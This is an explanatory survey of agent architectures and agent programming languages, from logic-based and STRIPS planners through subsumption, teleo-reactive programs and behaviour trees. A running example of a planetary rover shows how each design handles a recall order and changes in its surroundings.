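# Agent architectures and agent programming languages: a survey of the main designs

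## What is an agent architecture, and what is an agent programming language?

An agent architecture is the internal design of an autonomous program or robot, meaning its parts and how they work together to choose actions based on what it perceives. An agent programming language is used to write such systems, and its basic constructs are beliefs, goals, plans or commitments instead of the variables and procedures of an ordinary language. Both ideas belong to artificial intelligence, but mainstream AI researchers gave little thought to building agents until the mid to late 1980s, according to Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) in *Intelligent agents*, an early survey of the field.

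No definition of "agent" is universally accepted. Wooldridge and Jennings report the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses the rest of AI. Wooldridge's later textbook chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, finds agreement only that autonomy is central, and defines an agent as a computer system that sits in some environment and can act there on its own to meet its design objectives. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), a glossary from two international standards bodies, defines an agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals. A working definition that fits all of these is a program or robot that repeatedly perceives its environment and chooses actions without a person dictating each one.

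That definition is broad. Wooldridge counts the thermostat as an agent, and also xbiff, a small Unix program that monitors a mailbox and changes an icon when mail arrives. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, even include the clock, which they call a degenerate agent because it has no percepts. They treat the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. This seems right, since the interesting differences are in how agents work internally.

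Under this definition, an agent that receives a request decides whether to act on it. In object-oriented programming, the style of Java and similar languages, the caller decides, because a procedure that one object makes public runs whenever another object calls it. Wooldridge repeats a slogan for this difference: "Objects do it for free; agents do it for money." The difference matters a good deal to anyone who operates an agent. On this view, an order to stop is one more input for the agent's design to handle, and the definition doesn't guarantee that the design handles it well.

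### A rover with a recall order

A rover on a distant planet can serve as an invented example. Its job is to find rock samples, pick them up and bring them back to base while avoiding obstacles. An operator may at any moment send a recall order to break off and return to base. Most of this task resembles a problem that Wooldridge describes, adapted from the AI researcher Luc Steels, in which vehicles without a detailed map look for samples on terrain full of hills and valleys. The samples tend to lie in clusters, and the vehicles find their way back by driving towards a radio signal that grows stronger near the mothership. The recall order and the radio link that carries it are additions to Steels's problem.

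Suppose the rover has five yes-or-no readings: obstacle ahead, sample underneath, gripper full, at base, and incoming recall message. It can drive, turn, pick up and put down.

### The loop from percept to action

Wooldridge gives an abstract model that covers this rover and any other agent. Let S be the set of states the environment can be in, P the set of percepts (what the sensors can deliver), I the set of the agent's internal states and A the set of its actions. Three functions then describe the agent:

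```
see    : S → P
next   : I × P → I
action : I → A
```

The function *see* turns the state of the environment into a percept. *Next* takes the current internal state and the new percept and returns a new internal state. *Action* takes that internal state and returns an action. The agent starts in an initial internal state i₀, perceives the environment in state s, moves to the internal state next(i₀, see(s)), performs the action assigned to that state, and repeats the cycle. This cycle was first used to describe earlier systems, and it is still used for present-day agents built on large language models. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an "agentic loop" in its glossary of terms for such agents as gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome.

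The rover's internal state can be just the latest percept and a flag called *recalled*, which starts switched off. While the flag is off, *action* returns "pick up" when there is a sample under the rover and "drive towards the signal" when the gripper is full. Suppose the recall message arrives in cycle 40, while the rover is searching with an empty gripper, and lasts only for that cycle. *Next* switches the flag on, and *action* returns "drive towards the signal". In cycle 41 the percept no longer contains the message, but the flag is still on, so the rover keeps heading home. Without the flag, *action* would depend on the current percept alone, and the rover would head home for one cycle and then resume its search unless the operator kept transmitting. Wooldridge calls such an agent purely reactive.

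If two environment states produce the same percept, the agent cannot tell them apart, however well the rest of it is designed. Wooldridge's example is a thermostat, which senses the temperature of the room but not who is Prime Minister. When a hill blocks the rover's radio, the rover cannot tell whether the operator has sent a recall. Given the same past percepts, it will do the same thing in either case.

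The model also represents the environment as a function, env : S × A → ℘(S), where ℘(S) is the set of all subsets of S. It assigns a set of possible next states to each state and action, because the same action can have different results, such as when the rover's wheels slip instead of gripping. A run of the system is then a history, an alternating sequence of states and actions, and the agent's behaviour in that environment is the set of all its possible histories. A property that holds in every one of them is an invariant. Wooldridge's example is a reactor controller under which the reactor never blows up. A sensible invariant for the rover would be that it turns for home within, say, ten cycles of receiving a recall order. No design could guarantee that it arrives home if the wheels can stick.

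### Same behaviour, different machinery

An even simpler model has no internal state. In it, *action* maps the whole sequence of percepts so far to an action. Wooldridge points out that agents with internal state can do no more than agents without it. The internal state can be worked out from the initial state, the function *next* and the list of percepts, so the percept history already determines what the agent does. Conversely, an agent with internal state can reproduce any agent of the simpler kind by keeping the list of percepts as its state and using *next* to add each new one to the end. With unlimited memory, the two models therefore allow exactly the same behaviours.

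Beliefs, plans and layers are all ways of organising the internal state and the two functions that work on it. None of them makes a new behaviour possible in principle. Architectures differ in how they compute an action from a history, which matters enormously in practice. Russell and Norvig consider an agent that stores its entire mapping from histories to actions as a table and looks up each action. They estimate that the table for chess alone would have about 35¹⁰⁰ entries. The rover's five readings give 32 possible percepts, so after a hundred cycles there are 32¹⁰⁰ possible histories, or about 10¹⁵⁰. The flag and a handful of rules produce the same behaviour in a few lines.

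Time limits complicate the claim further. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian separate the agent function, an abstract mapping from percept histories to actions, from the agent program that runs on a machine. A machine executes only a finite number of instructions in one time step. If the program has not reached a decision by then, the machine outputs no action or repeats the previous one. Many agent functions therefore have no program that implements them on a given machine, even when a program exists that would eventually produce the right answer. Their example is a chess program that would choose perfect moves by searching every line to the end of the game, but would run out of time and lose.

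Russell and Subramanian also point out that, because of delay, the action that follows a percept may be a response to much earlier percepts. If a rover needs twenty seconds to work out a route and does not look at new percepts while it does so, a recall order that arrives two seconds in must wait another eighteen. Anything the rover does in the meantime is a response to an older situation. So "the same behaviours in principle" holds only for agents that compute instantly. For other agents, how the architecture computes determines what they can do in time.

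### Theory, architecture and language

Wooldridge and Jennings divided the subject into three parts in their 1994 workshop paper, *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, and kept the division in their 1995 survey. Agent theory covers what an agent is, what properties it should have and how to express them formally, so a theory is in effect a specification. Work on architectures covers which software or hardware structures would produce a system with those properties. Work on languages covers the right primitives for programming such a system and how to compile or execute the programs.

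The rover's recall order appears at each level. A theory might specify in some logic that a recalled agent gives up every goal except returning to base. The architecture determines where the record of the recall is stored and which component reads it first. The language determines whether the programmer can write "on recall, drop the sampling goal" as a single rule or has to implement that behaviour with loops and flags. Wooldridge and Jennings concede that the boundaries between the levels are sometimes unclear.

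Wooldridge and Jennings take their definition of "architecture" from the AI researcher Pattie Maes, who requires that the modules and their interactions explain how sensor data and the current internal state determine the agent's actions and its future internal state. In other words, the modules must compute *next* and *action*. Russell and Norvig use the word differently. They write "agent = architecture + program", where the architecture is the computing device, possibly with some software around it, on which the program runs. In their sense, two rovers with identical hardware have the same architecture even if only one of them plans. Wooldridge and Jennings's usage is more helpful for comparing designs.

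According to Wooldridge and Jennings, an agent language must at least have some structure that corresponds to an agent, and may also let programmers use beliefs, goals or other mental notions. These terms need not imply much philosophically. A belief in such a program is typically a stored statement, and it can be wrong. Wooldridge notes that a database may contain the formula Open(valve221) even though the valve is shut.

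The designs fall into four families. A deliberative agent chooses its actions by reasoning over an explicit symbolic model of the world. A reactive agent maps what it senses directly to actions, with little or no model and no planning. A hybrid agent has separate layers for quick reaction and for planning. In a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, stored beliefs, goals and adopted plans determine what the agent does. An intention is a goal the agent has committed to, along with the partly executed plans it is using to reach that goal.

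These families overlap. The 1995 survey had no separate heading for BDI. It classed one BDI system, IRMA, as deliberative and another, the Procedural Reasoning System, as hybrid. Wooldridge's chapter later made BDI a separate class.

### Predictability and controllability

Someone about to put one of these designs in charge of the rover would want answers to three questions.

1. Can a person foretell the rover's next action, and how long does the rover take to choose it?
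2. What happens when the world changes in mid-task, for instance when a rockfall blocks the route to a sample?
3. What happens when a recall order arrives?

No family of designs has an easy way to handle a changing world. Programmers write ordinary procedures on the assumption that the starting conditions will stay true while the procedure runs and that there will still be a reason to finish it. Neither assumption is safe on a planet with rockfalls. But an agent that reconsiders its plans after every small change may never finish anything. Wooldridge compares these two failures to managers who press on with a doomed project and managers who flit between projects. He regards how to balance pursuing goals with reacting to events as an essentially open problem in agent design.

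*Predictability* is how well a person who knows the design and the situation can say in advance what the agent will do and how soon. The questions about the next action and a changing world test it. Predictability covers the agent's actions, not their results, so a person can be certain that the rover will drive forward without knowing whether its wheels will grip.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses the word more loosely, to mean how well people can anticipate measurable outcomes such as performance and safety. It argues that anticipating every step of a general-purpose system is impractical and sometimes undesirable. The paper imagines six self-driving systems with the same expected performance, 62.5%, an average that doesn't show which trips will go wrong. One system's failures depend on how winding the road is and another's on fog, so a simple formula can predict them,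 but for two of the six there may be no pattern. Predicting outcomes is a reasonable standard for a system whose workings nobody can read, but when a programmer has written the rules and plans by hand, it is fair to expect the next action to be predictable too.

*Controllability* is how reliably an operator can stop, redirect or restrict the agent while it runs. The recall order tests this, and so does the time the rover takes to choose, because a rover that decides slowly may also be slow to obey. Controllability has also become a practical concern for agents outside robotics. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists interruptibility among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents.

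Sources differ on how predictability relates to controllability. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* endorses the view that predictability is a prerequisite for effective human control. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) argues almost the reverse, that controllability is very important because some AI systems behave in ways that are hard to predict, which creates risks. The standard's view fits a simple stop better, since a switch that cuts power to the motors works even on a rover that nobody understands. Recalling the rover is harder, because it has to cross rough ground to get home, and an operator who cannot foresee trouble will not know when to send the order. Predictable systems can also be hard to control. A thermostat's next action is easy to foresee, but it has no percept for "stop", so the only way to overrule it is to cut its power.

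## How does an agent work that reasons or plans before it acts?

Deliberative agents reason over a symbolic model of the world. Some use rules to deduce one action per cycle, while others search for a plan, or sequence of actions, before taking the first one.

### The agent as theorem prover

In the purest design, which Wooldridge sets out, the internal state is a database of logical formulas, Δ, and the program is a set of deduction rules, ρ. The programmer writes them so that if Do(a) follows from the database, then a is the best action to perform. The function *action* becomes a search for proofs:

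1. Take each action a in turn and try to prove Do(a) from Δ using ρ. Perform the first one that has a proof.
2. If none has, go through the actions again and perform the first one that the rules do not forbid, meaning that ¬Do(a) has no proof.
3. If the rules forbid every action, do nothing.

Wooldridge's example is a robot that vacuums a room of 3 by 3 squares. It starts in square (0,0), facing north, and can suck, move forward one square or turn right. It senses only whether there is dirt underneath it, so *next* has to work out the robot's new position from the old one. Two of the rules are:

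```
In(x,y) ∧ Dirt(x,y)                    → Do(suck)
In(0,2) ∧ Facing(north) ∧ ¬Dirt(0,2)   → Do(turn)
```

The condition ¬Dirt(0,2) holds when the database contains no formula Dirt(0,2), and it gives sucking priority over moving. Similar rules take the robot forward from (0,0) and (0,1). If the only dirt lies in (0,1), the first five cycles go like this:

| Cycle | Percept | Database after the update | Action with a proof |
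|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | In(0,0), Facing(north) | forward |
| 2 | dirt | In(0,1), Facing(north), Dirt(0,1) | suck |
| 3 | nothing | In(0,1), Facing(north) | forward |
| 4 | nothing | In(0,2), Facing(north) | turn |
| 5 | nothing | In(0,2), Facing(east) | forward |

More rules lead the robot through the remaining squares to (2,2) and back to the start.

The consequences of rules like these are easy to miss. Suppose the rover uses such rules, and its programmer adds Recalled ∧ ¬AtBase → Do(drive home) and the condition ¬Recalled to every other rule. When recalled, the rover will drive to base. Once it is there, no rule proves any Do formula, so the procedure moves to its second stage and picks the first action that nothing forbids, which may well be driving off again. To keep the rover at base, the programmer has to explicitly forbid every action there.

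The search for proofs may also take too long. Wooldridge notes that if the agent uses full first-order logic with sound and complete rules, its decision procedure may never finish. Weaker logics are faster, but they lack some of the simple, clean semantics that made the approach attractive. Logic is still used to program agents in languages such as Golog and Concurrent MetateM.

### Planning with STRIPS operators

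A planner is given a description of what each action does, a starting state and a goal, and it has to find a route from one to the other. The vacuum robot doesn't have to do this, because the programmer has already written its route into the rules.

An earlier system by Cordell Green treated planning as one large proof. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) objected in *STRIPS* that such a system needs axioms for everything an action leaves unchanged, for instance that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. Researchers call this the frame problem. STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, deals with it by describing each action with an operator, which has a precondition, a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add. Every fact on neither list stays as it was. STRIPS uses a theorem prover only for questions about a single state, such as whether the goal holds in it, and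 a separate search to move from state to state.

Three operators are enough for the rover:

```
DRIVE(x, y)     needs    At(x), Clear(x, y)
                deletes  At(x)
                adds     At(y)

PICKUP(r, x)    needs    At(x), RockAt(r, x), GripperEmpty
                deletes  RockAt(r, x), GripperEmpty
                adds     Holding(r)

DROP(r, x)      needs    At(x), Holding(r)
                deletes  Holding(r)
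                adds     RockAt(r, x), GripperEmpty
```

At the start the rover is at base with an empty gripper, Rock1 is at a place called Site, and the way is clear in both directions. The goal is RockAt(Rock1, Base). STRIPS works backwards from what is missing:

1. The goal does not hold yet. DROP(Rock1, Base) would add it, but needs Holding(Rock1).
2. PICKUP(Rock1, Site) would add that, but needs At(Site).
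3. DRIVE(Base, Site) would add that, and everything it needs is already true. STRIPS applies it to the model, which deletes At(Base) and adds At(Site).
4. PICKUP(Rock1, Site) now applies, and the model gains Holding(Rock1).
5. DROP also needs At(Base). That was true at the start, but the drive deleted it, so STRIPS inserts DRIVE(Site, Base) and then applies DROP.

The plan is DRIVE(Base, Site), PICKUP(Rock1, Site), DRIVE(Site, Base), DROP(Rock1, Base). The rover has not moved yet. With more rocks and places, several operators could often supply a missing fact, and the search would branch into a tree.

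### Shakey and the sense-plan-act loop

The Stanford Research Institute developed STRIPS for Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera, a range finder and touch sensors. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) collects the technical reports of the project, which ran from 1966 to 1972. Shakey is the standard example of a sense-plan-act loop. Its sensors update a model of the world, STRIPS searches that model for a plan, and a program called PLANEX executes the plan by calling ready-made routines, such as one for going through a doorway. The model for the main experiments began with 170 formulas. Shakey's world was simple, with half a dozen rooms containing large geometric blocks, and paint that made their edges visible to the camera (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, *Shakey*, 2017).

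PLANEX uses a table showing which facts each step of the plan supplies to later steps. After every action, it looks for the latest step from which the rest of the plan would still work, and performs that step. It can therefore repeat a step that failed or skip one that is no longer needed because of a lucky change. If no step qualifies, STRIPS plans again.

In one experiment, the team told Shakey to block a door with a box, which took a plan of five actions. They then put another box, which was not in Shakey's model, in front of a doorway on the route. Shakey photographed the obstacle, calculated its size and position, and added it to the model, assuming without testing that the box could be pushed. STRIPS had stored the plan with variables in place of particular rooms and doors, so PLANEX could fill in a different room and send Shakey around the obstacle without a new search.

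In *Cross-Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture*, Bryson criticises the traditional pipeline from perception through reasoning to action for assuming that reasoning can be separated from perception and action. Shakey's builders had already made that separation less strict by having some of the robot's movement routines take pictures along the way and correct small errors themselves.

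### Soar

Soar, an architecture from the early 1980s, deliberates without a separate planner. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes its decision cycle. New input enters working memory, and all matching rules fire in parallel, some proposing operators and others stating preferences among them. A fixed procedure then selects one operator, further rules apply it, and Soar sends commands to the motors. If the preferences don't settle the choice, for instance between driving to rock A and driving to rock B, Soar reaches an impasse. It then opens a substate, where it tries to resolve the impasse using the same kind of cycle. Any planning happens in this substate, as the agent tries out operators on an imagined state. Each cycle begins with input, so a Soar rover can receive a recall order while it is still deliberating. A rule that prefers "return to base" to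 every other operator would then lead the rover to select it.

### The cost of thinking first

Suppose an agent starts reasoning at time t₁ and reaches a decision at t₂. It has *calculative rationality* if the action it chooses was the best one at t₁. Wooldridge points out that this is not good enough when the world changes faster than the agent can decide. For example, a rockfall may close the northern route while the rover is still proving that this route is best. Shakey mostly avoided the problem because little else in its rooms moved. Its builders knew this, and *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) lists static environments among the restrictions that research on robot planning had worked under.

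The gap between t₁ and t₂ can be very large. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied the simplest version of the problem, with a finite list of yes-or-no facts, complete knowledge of the starting state and actions that always work. Even deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. A computer can do it using memory polynomial in the size of the problem, but it is as hard as any problem that can be solved within that limit. If such problems have no fast algorithm, as is usually assumed, the worst-case time grows very quickly with the size of the problem.

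Bylander's argument for the memory bound also shows why planning can take so long. To check whether a plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another, a program can try every possible state as the halfway point and test each half in the same way. It needs to remember only about log N states at a time, but it may have to try a great many. A problem with 20 places, 10 rocks and a rover that can carry only one rock at a time has about 3 × 10¹⁴ possible states.

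The problem stays PSPACE-complete even when each operator has at most two preconditions and two effects, as DRIVE does. It becomes easy if operators have no preconditions, or if they have only positive preconditions and one effect each, but the rover's operators meet neither condition. The exact difficulty for operators with one precondition and one effect was still open when *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) addressed it.

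These are worst cases, and the rover's ordinary work is much easier because it can fetch the rocks one by one. Later planners gained most of their speed by exploiting structure of this kind. They use heuristics, which are quick estimates of how far a state is from the goal, and explore the most promising states first. One common heuristic ignores the delete lists. In the rover's problem, At(Base) then stays true after the rover drives away, so three steps seem to be enough: DRIVE(Base, Site), PICKUP(Rock1, Site), DROP(Rock1, Base). The real plan has four steps, but three is a useful estimate and quick to compute. LAMA, a widely used planner, combines several heuristics and search queues, according to *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025).

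Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave LAMA and two competition-winning planners 360 hard tasks, with one processor core and 30 minutes per task. The planners solved 204, 227 and 234, typically within seconds. The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, but it used far more computing power and couldn't guarantee that its plans would be valid. On the 45 tasks from a domain called Rovers, LAMA solved 34 and Gemini solved 16. Planning is now often fast, but even the best of the three planners failed on 126 tasks within the limits. Peter Hart, who helped build Shakey, writes in the article by Kuipers and colleagues of a "chasm" between printing a plan, which is all these planners had to do, and planning for a robot that must carry the plan out.

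### Would the rover be predictable, and would it come back?

An operator can read the four-step plan before the rover moves, and can reject it. A program can also check the plan. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan from the language models through a validator, which tests whether the steps lead to the goal. If the planner breaks ties in a fixed way, a copy of it on Earth with the same model will produce the same plan. No other family of designs gives an operator so much to inspect in advance. It is much harder to predict how long the rover will take to produce the plan, because the worst-case bound is too large to be useful. A programmer can impose a time limit, but then has to decide what the rover does if it has no plan by then.

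If the world changes during a task, the rover can respond only if its model includes the change. PLANEX would detect a rockfall that the camera had recorded and look for another way. But if the gripper closes on nothing and no sensor checks it, the add list of PICKUP still puts Holding(Rock1) into the model, and the rover returns with an empty gripper. Keeping a model accurate in a messy world is hard enough that the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued for doing without one.

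A recall order replaces the goal with At(Base). From the sampling site, the new plan has one step, DRIVE(Site, Base), and finding it takes almost no time. Most of the delay comes from whatever the rover is doing when the order arrives. If it is running a long search, the order waits until the search ends, unless the programmer has made incoming messages interrupt it. If the rover is driving, an executive like PLANEX won't respond until the drive is over, because it chooses the next step only when an action ends.

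The order can also fail because the model is wrong. Suppose the rover mistakes a shadow for a boulder and deletes Clear(Site, Base). The planner then finds no route home, so the rover stays where it is even though the way is open. Shakey's path-checking program made similar errors. Nilsson reports that it mistook the texture of the floor tiles for an obstacle at steep camera angles, and that shadows and reflections could also cause false detections. With a symbolic model, the operator can at least find which fact is missing and put it back.

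## How can an agent act well without a model of the world?

A reactive agent reads its sensors afresh in every cycle, so an old mistake can't strand it the way a wrongly recorded boulder stranded the planning rover. A shadow may still fool its sensors, but only while the shadow is in view. The drawback is that the agent cannot plan ahead. Researchers began to build such agents in the mid-1980s, and the best-known design is Brooks's subsumption architecture.

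### Layers of simple machines

A robot that senses, plans and then acts needs all three stages before it can do anything. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, instead divided the control system by behaviour, into layers that each connect sensors to motors. He listed eight levels of competence. At level 0 the robot avoids contact with objects, at level 1 it wanders, and at level 2 it heads for distant places that look reachable. The 1986 design allowed for models, since at the upper levels the robot builds maps and makes plans. But the parts Brooks had built, levels 0 and 1 and some of level 2, keep no lasting map.

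Each layer consists of modules, and each module is a finite state machine that can also store a few values. A module changes state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. None of the modules Brooks wrote has more than sixteen states. Wires carry messages between modules, and there is no shared memory or central controller. Each input holds only the latest message, so messages often get lost.

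A new layer takes control by attaching wires to the layers below it. In *suppression*, a message on the new wire replaces a module's normal input and blocks that input for a set time. In *inhibition*, the message blocks a module's output for a set time without replacing it.

Level 0 works like this:

1. The Sonar module turns echoes into a picture of the obstacles around the robot.
2. Feelforce treats each obstacle as pushing the robot away, more strongly the closer it is, and adds up the pushes.
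3. If the total is large enough, Runaway sends a heading to Turn, which turns the robot and passes the command on to Forward.
4. Whenever something is dead ahead, Collide sends Forward a message to halt.

Level 1 adds Wander, which picks a new heading every ten seconds or so, and Avoid, which bends that heading away from obstacles. Avoid's output suppresses Runaway's. Level 2 suppresses Wander's output and sends headings towards a chosen destination to Avoid instead. Neither level takes over the halt wire, so the robot still stops for obstacles whichever layer is steering. A higher layer has control only while it sends messages, so if it breaks down, the layers below carry on without it.

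The robot spent several hours in a laboratory and a machine room without hitting anything, although Brooks notes that the moving obstacles were deliberately kept slow. Under level 0 alone, it found an open space and stayed there until something approached, and two people could herd it through doorways. With level 2, it squeezed between obstacles to reach its destination. Sometimes a sonar error gave it a destination behind a wall, and it stopped where the pull of the goal balanced the push of the wall until a module that detects idleness started a new search.

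*A Robot that Walks* (Brooks, 1989) describes a later robot with six legs and a network of 57 machines. Brooks built the network in eight steps, from standing up to following a person, without changing any existing part. No machine contains a description of walking. When one machine lifts a leg, a reflex swings that leg forward, and another machine moves all the other legs back a little to compensate, which pushes the body forward. A separate machine triggers the legs in sequence. At this stage the robot could walk over rough ground, but it pitched and rolled a good deal. Later layers that responded to the force on each leg and the tilt of the body cut the spread of its pitch readings on a test obstacle by almost half.

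In a subsumption rover, the *recalled* flag has to be an extra machine that changes state when the recall order arrives and then keeps sending the heading for home, because sending it once might not be enough. In the 1986 robot, Turn ignores new headings while the robot is moving, so a "head for base" command sent once in mid-drive would be lost. In the walking robot, suppression lasts only two clock ticks, or 0.08 seconds, after each message.

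### Rules in order of priority

Wooldridge gives a simpler version of subsumption that replaces the machines and wires with rules. Each behaviour is a pair (c, a), where c is a set of percepts and a is an action. The behaviour fires when the current percept is in c. A total order ranks all the behaviours, and *action* works in two steps:

1. Collect every behaviour that fires.
2. Return the action of the one that no other firing behaviour outranks, or no action if none fires.

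Lower layers override higher ones in Wooldridge's version, the reverse of Brooks's design. Avoiding obstacles takes precedence in both, because Wooldridge ranks it highest and Brooks's higher layers do not interfere with the halt wire.

Selecting an action takes at most on the order of n² steps, where n is the number of behaviours or percepts, whichever is larger. With ten of each, that is about a hundred steps. A planner has no comparable guarantee. Wooldridge adds that a circuit can make the choice in constant time, on the order of nanoseconds.

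Steels, whose rock-collecting problem is the basis of the rover example, called logic-based agents "entirely unrealistic" for it. His solution for a single vehicle has five rules, with the highest priority first:

```
1. obstacle ahead                    → change direction
2. carrying a sample, at base        → drop the sample
3. carrying a sample, not at base    → travel up the gradient
4. sample detected                   → pick it up
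5. always                            → move randomly
```

The gradient is the strength of the radio signal from base, so "up" means towards home. An empty rover wanders (rule 5) until it finds a rock and picks it up (rule 4). From the next cycle it drives home (rule 3), past any other rocks on the way, and rule 1 interrupts whenever a boulder is ahead. At base, it drops the rock (rule 2) and wanders again.

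Samples tend to lie in clusters, but this rover keeps no record of where it found the last one. Steels's remedy is to let the vehicles drop radioactive crumbs. Rule 3 becomes "drop 2 crumbs and travel up the gradient", and a new rule goes between rules 4 and 5:

```
crumbs detected → pick up 1 crumb and travel down the gradient
```

Suppose a rover brings a rock home and leaves two crumbs at each spot along its route. A second rover meets the trail and follows it outwards, taking one crumb from each spot. If it finds a rock, it adds two more at each spot on the way back, which makes three. If the cluster is empty, one crumb remains at each spot, and the next rover to follow the trail removes it. Each successful trip therefore strengthens the trail, which disappears after enough wasted ones. The rovers use the crumbs to share information about where the rocks are, without storing a map or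 sending messages.

According to Wooldridge, Steels's method comes close to the best possible performance in many situations, and losing one vehicle makes little difference. In his 1998 survey *Architectures and applications of intelligent agents*, Jörg Müller accepts that the simulation showed a remarkable improvement, but finds it unclear how far the method extends to other tasks and environments.

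### Where the recall rule goes

If the rover's receiver supplies the *recalled* flag as another reading, the programmer can add a rule to Steels's list: recalled and not at base → travel up the gradient. The rover's next action then depends on the rule's position in the list.

| Position of the recall rule | What a recalled rover does |
|---|---|
| Above obstacle avoidance | Heads straight for base, even into a boulder |
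| Just below obstacle avoidance | Turns away from boulders, and otherwise heads for base |
| Just below "pick it up" | Stops for any sample it comes across |
| Just below the crumb rule | Follows any trail it meets, away from base |
| Below "move randomly" | Never responds |

The second position is the sensible one. In the third, a rover whose gripper jams will try to pick up the same rock forever. This problem is easy to miss because a rover that has picked up a rock goes home anyway.

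The rover also needs a rule that keeps it at base, or random movement will take it out again. That rule has to rank below "drop the sample", or a recalled rover carrying a sample would stay at base without dropping it.

Even with the rules in the right order, the rover may not get back to base. Suppose a long cliff is in the way, and "change direction" turns the rover on the spot until the way ahead is clear. In the next cycle it detects no obstacle, so the recall rule turns it back up the gradient, towards the cliff. It can repeat these two moves until its battery runs out. Anyone who has read the rules can predict what the rover will do in each cycle more confidently than they could for any planner. Whether it will ever reach base is harder to predict, because that depends on how its responses combine with the shape of the ground. Driving along the cliff for a minute before trying again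 would help, but this requires a timer, and therefore a little internal state.

### Working out the reactions in advance

A reactive agent can act well without a model of its own if its designer uses one before the agent runs. In the *situated automata* of Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling, the designer specifies the agent in logic, and a compiler turns the specification into a simple circuit that does no logical reasoning. Nilsson's *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* describes Kaelbling's language GAPPS, in which the programmer writes rules that reduce goals to simpler goals and finally to actions. The compiler searches these rules in advance, so the circuit has to cover every possible contingency.

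Marcel Schoppers proposed the *universal plan*, which also covers every situation. Wooldridge describes it as a decision tree that gives a suitable action for any state the agent might be in. If the rover drops its rock, it doesn't need a new plan, because the tree already has a branch for a rover without a rock. Matthew Ginsberg objected that several domains have far too many situations to prepare for, so the agent must leave most of its planning until it meets them. Even the rover's problem with 20 places and 10 rocks has far too many states for a plan to list one by one. A universal plan is practical only where a few tests can sort the states into large groups, with one action for each group.

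Nilsson's own *teleo-reactive programs* are ordered lists of rules aimed at a goal. This one, adapted from his navigation example, takes the rover home:

```
at base              → do nothing
facing the signal    → drive
otherwise            → rotate
```

The program performs the action of the first rule whose condition holds, and continues it as long as that rule remains the first whose condition holds. The programmer writes the list backwards from the goal, so that each action normally brings about a condition higher in the list, which Nilsson calls the regression property. For example, driving should eventually put the rover at base, and rotating should eventually make it face the signal. If a list has this property and at least one of its conditions always holds, the agent will reach its goal when sensing and acting never fail. It will still get there after occasional failures, provided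 that the environment doesn't interfere with its actions too often.

Because of the cliff, driving towards the signal is no longer guaranteed to lead to base. Nilsson's program for rough ground picks a point to one side of the obstacle and calls itself to go there first. It abandons the detour as soon as the direct route is clear.

Actions can themselves be teleo-reactive programs, and the agent continuously evaluates the conditions at every level. If "recalled → go home" is the first rule of the rover's main program, a recall order takes effect even in the middle of a drive. Shakey's PLANEX would have finished the drive first. Nilsson assumes, however, that the computer can test all these conditions much faster than events unfold. He also found the programs awkward to debug, because they cope so well with surprises that they often work despite mistakes. Those mistakes may cause trouble only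 when a larger program uses the faulty one.

### Behaviour trees and what a checker can find in them

Robot builders now often write reactive control as a *behaviour tree*. Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *BehaVerify*, list drones that inspect structures and a mining robot that places explosive charges among its uses. At regular intervals the tree receives a signal called a tick and runs again from the root. Each node returns success, failure or running. A *sequence* runs its children in order until one fails or is still running. A *selector* tries its children in order until one succeeds or is still running. The leaves test conditions or perform actions. A tree for the rover, with obstacle avoidance inside the driving actions, might be:

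```
selector
    sequence:  recalled?       return to base
    sequence:  gripper full?   return to base    drop sample
    sequence:  sample here?    pick up
    explore
```

Without a recall order, the first test fails and the selector tries the next branch. If the order arrives while the rover is exploring, the test succeeds at the next tick, "return to base" reports that it is running, and the selector doesn't try the later branches. Once the rover is home, the action reports success at every tick, so the rover stays there.

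This holds only if the tree restarts its tests at every tick. Some libraries offer sequences with memory, which resume the child that was running and skip the tests before it. Serbinowska and colleagues found that this can cause a failure when they rebuilt a published drone controller. If the battery became critical while the drone was responding to a low battery, the tree would resume its earlier action and skip the test that should have made the drone land. A recall test could fail to run for the same reason.

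They found the fault with a model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a system against a stated property. The original study's requirements had not included a check on the battery. Their tool, BehaVerify, translates a tree into input for an existing checker and treats a whole tick as one step. On a test tree of 2,055 nodes, the checker needed about two seconds for one kind of property and about two and a half minutes for another. When each node visit counted as a separate step, it exceeded its five-minute limit on a tree of 519 nodes. The team also rebuilt a Mars rover example and confirmed that the rover does not always hibernate in a storm, because its response to low power takes priority. This is the same kind of mistake as misplacing the recall rule.

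Another of their experiments shows that an agent can make only safe moves and still fail to reach its goal. A neural network chose each move for a drone on a 10 by 10 grid with 22 obstacles. The team trained two networks, one with perfect accuracy on its training data and one with 99.95%. BehaVerify tabulated each network's choice for all 10,000 combinations of position and goal, and the checker proved that neither would ever steer the drone into an obstacle. But only the perfect network always reached goals that were free of obstacles. The other could stop on the way and never move again, which testing its moves for collisions would not have revealed.

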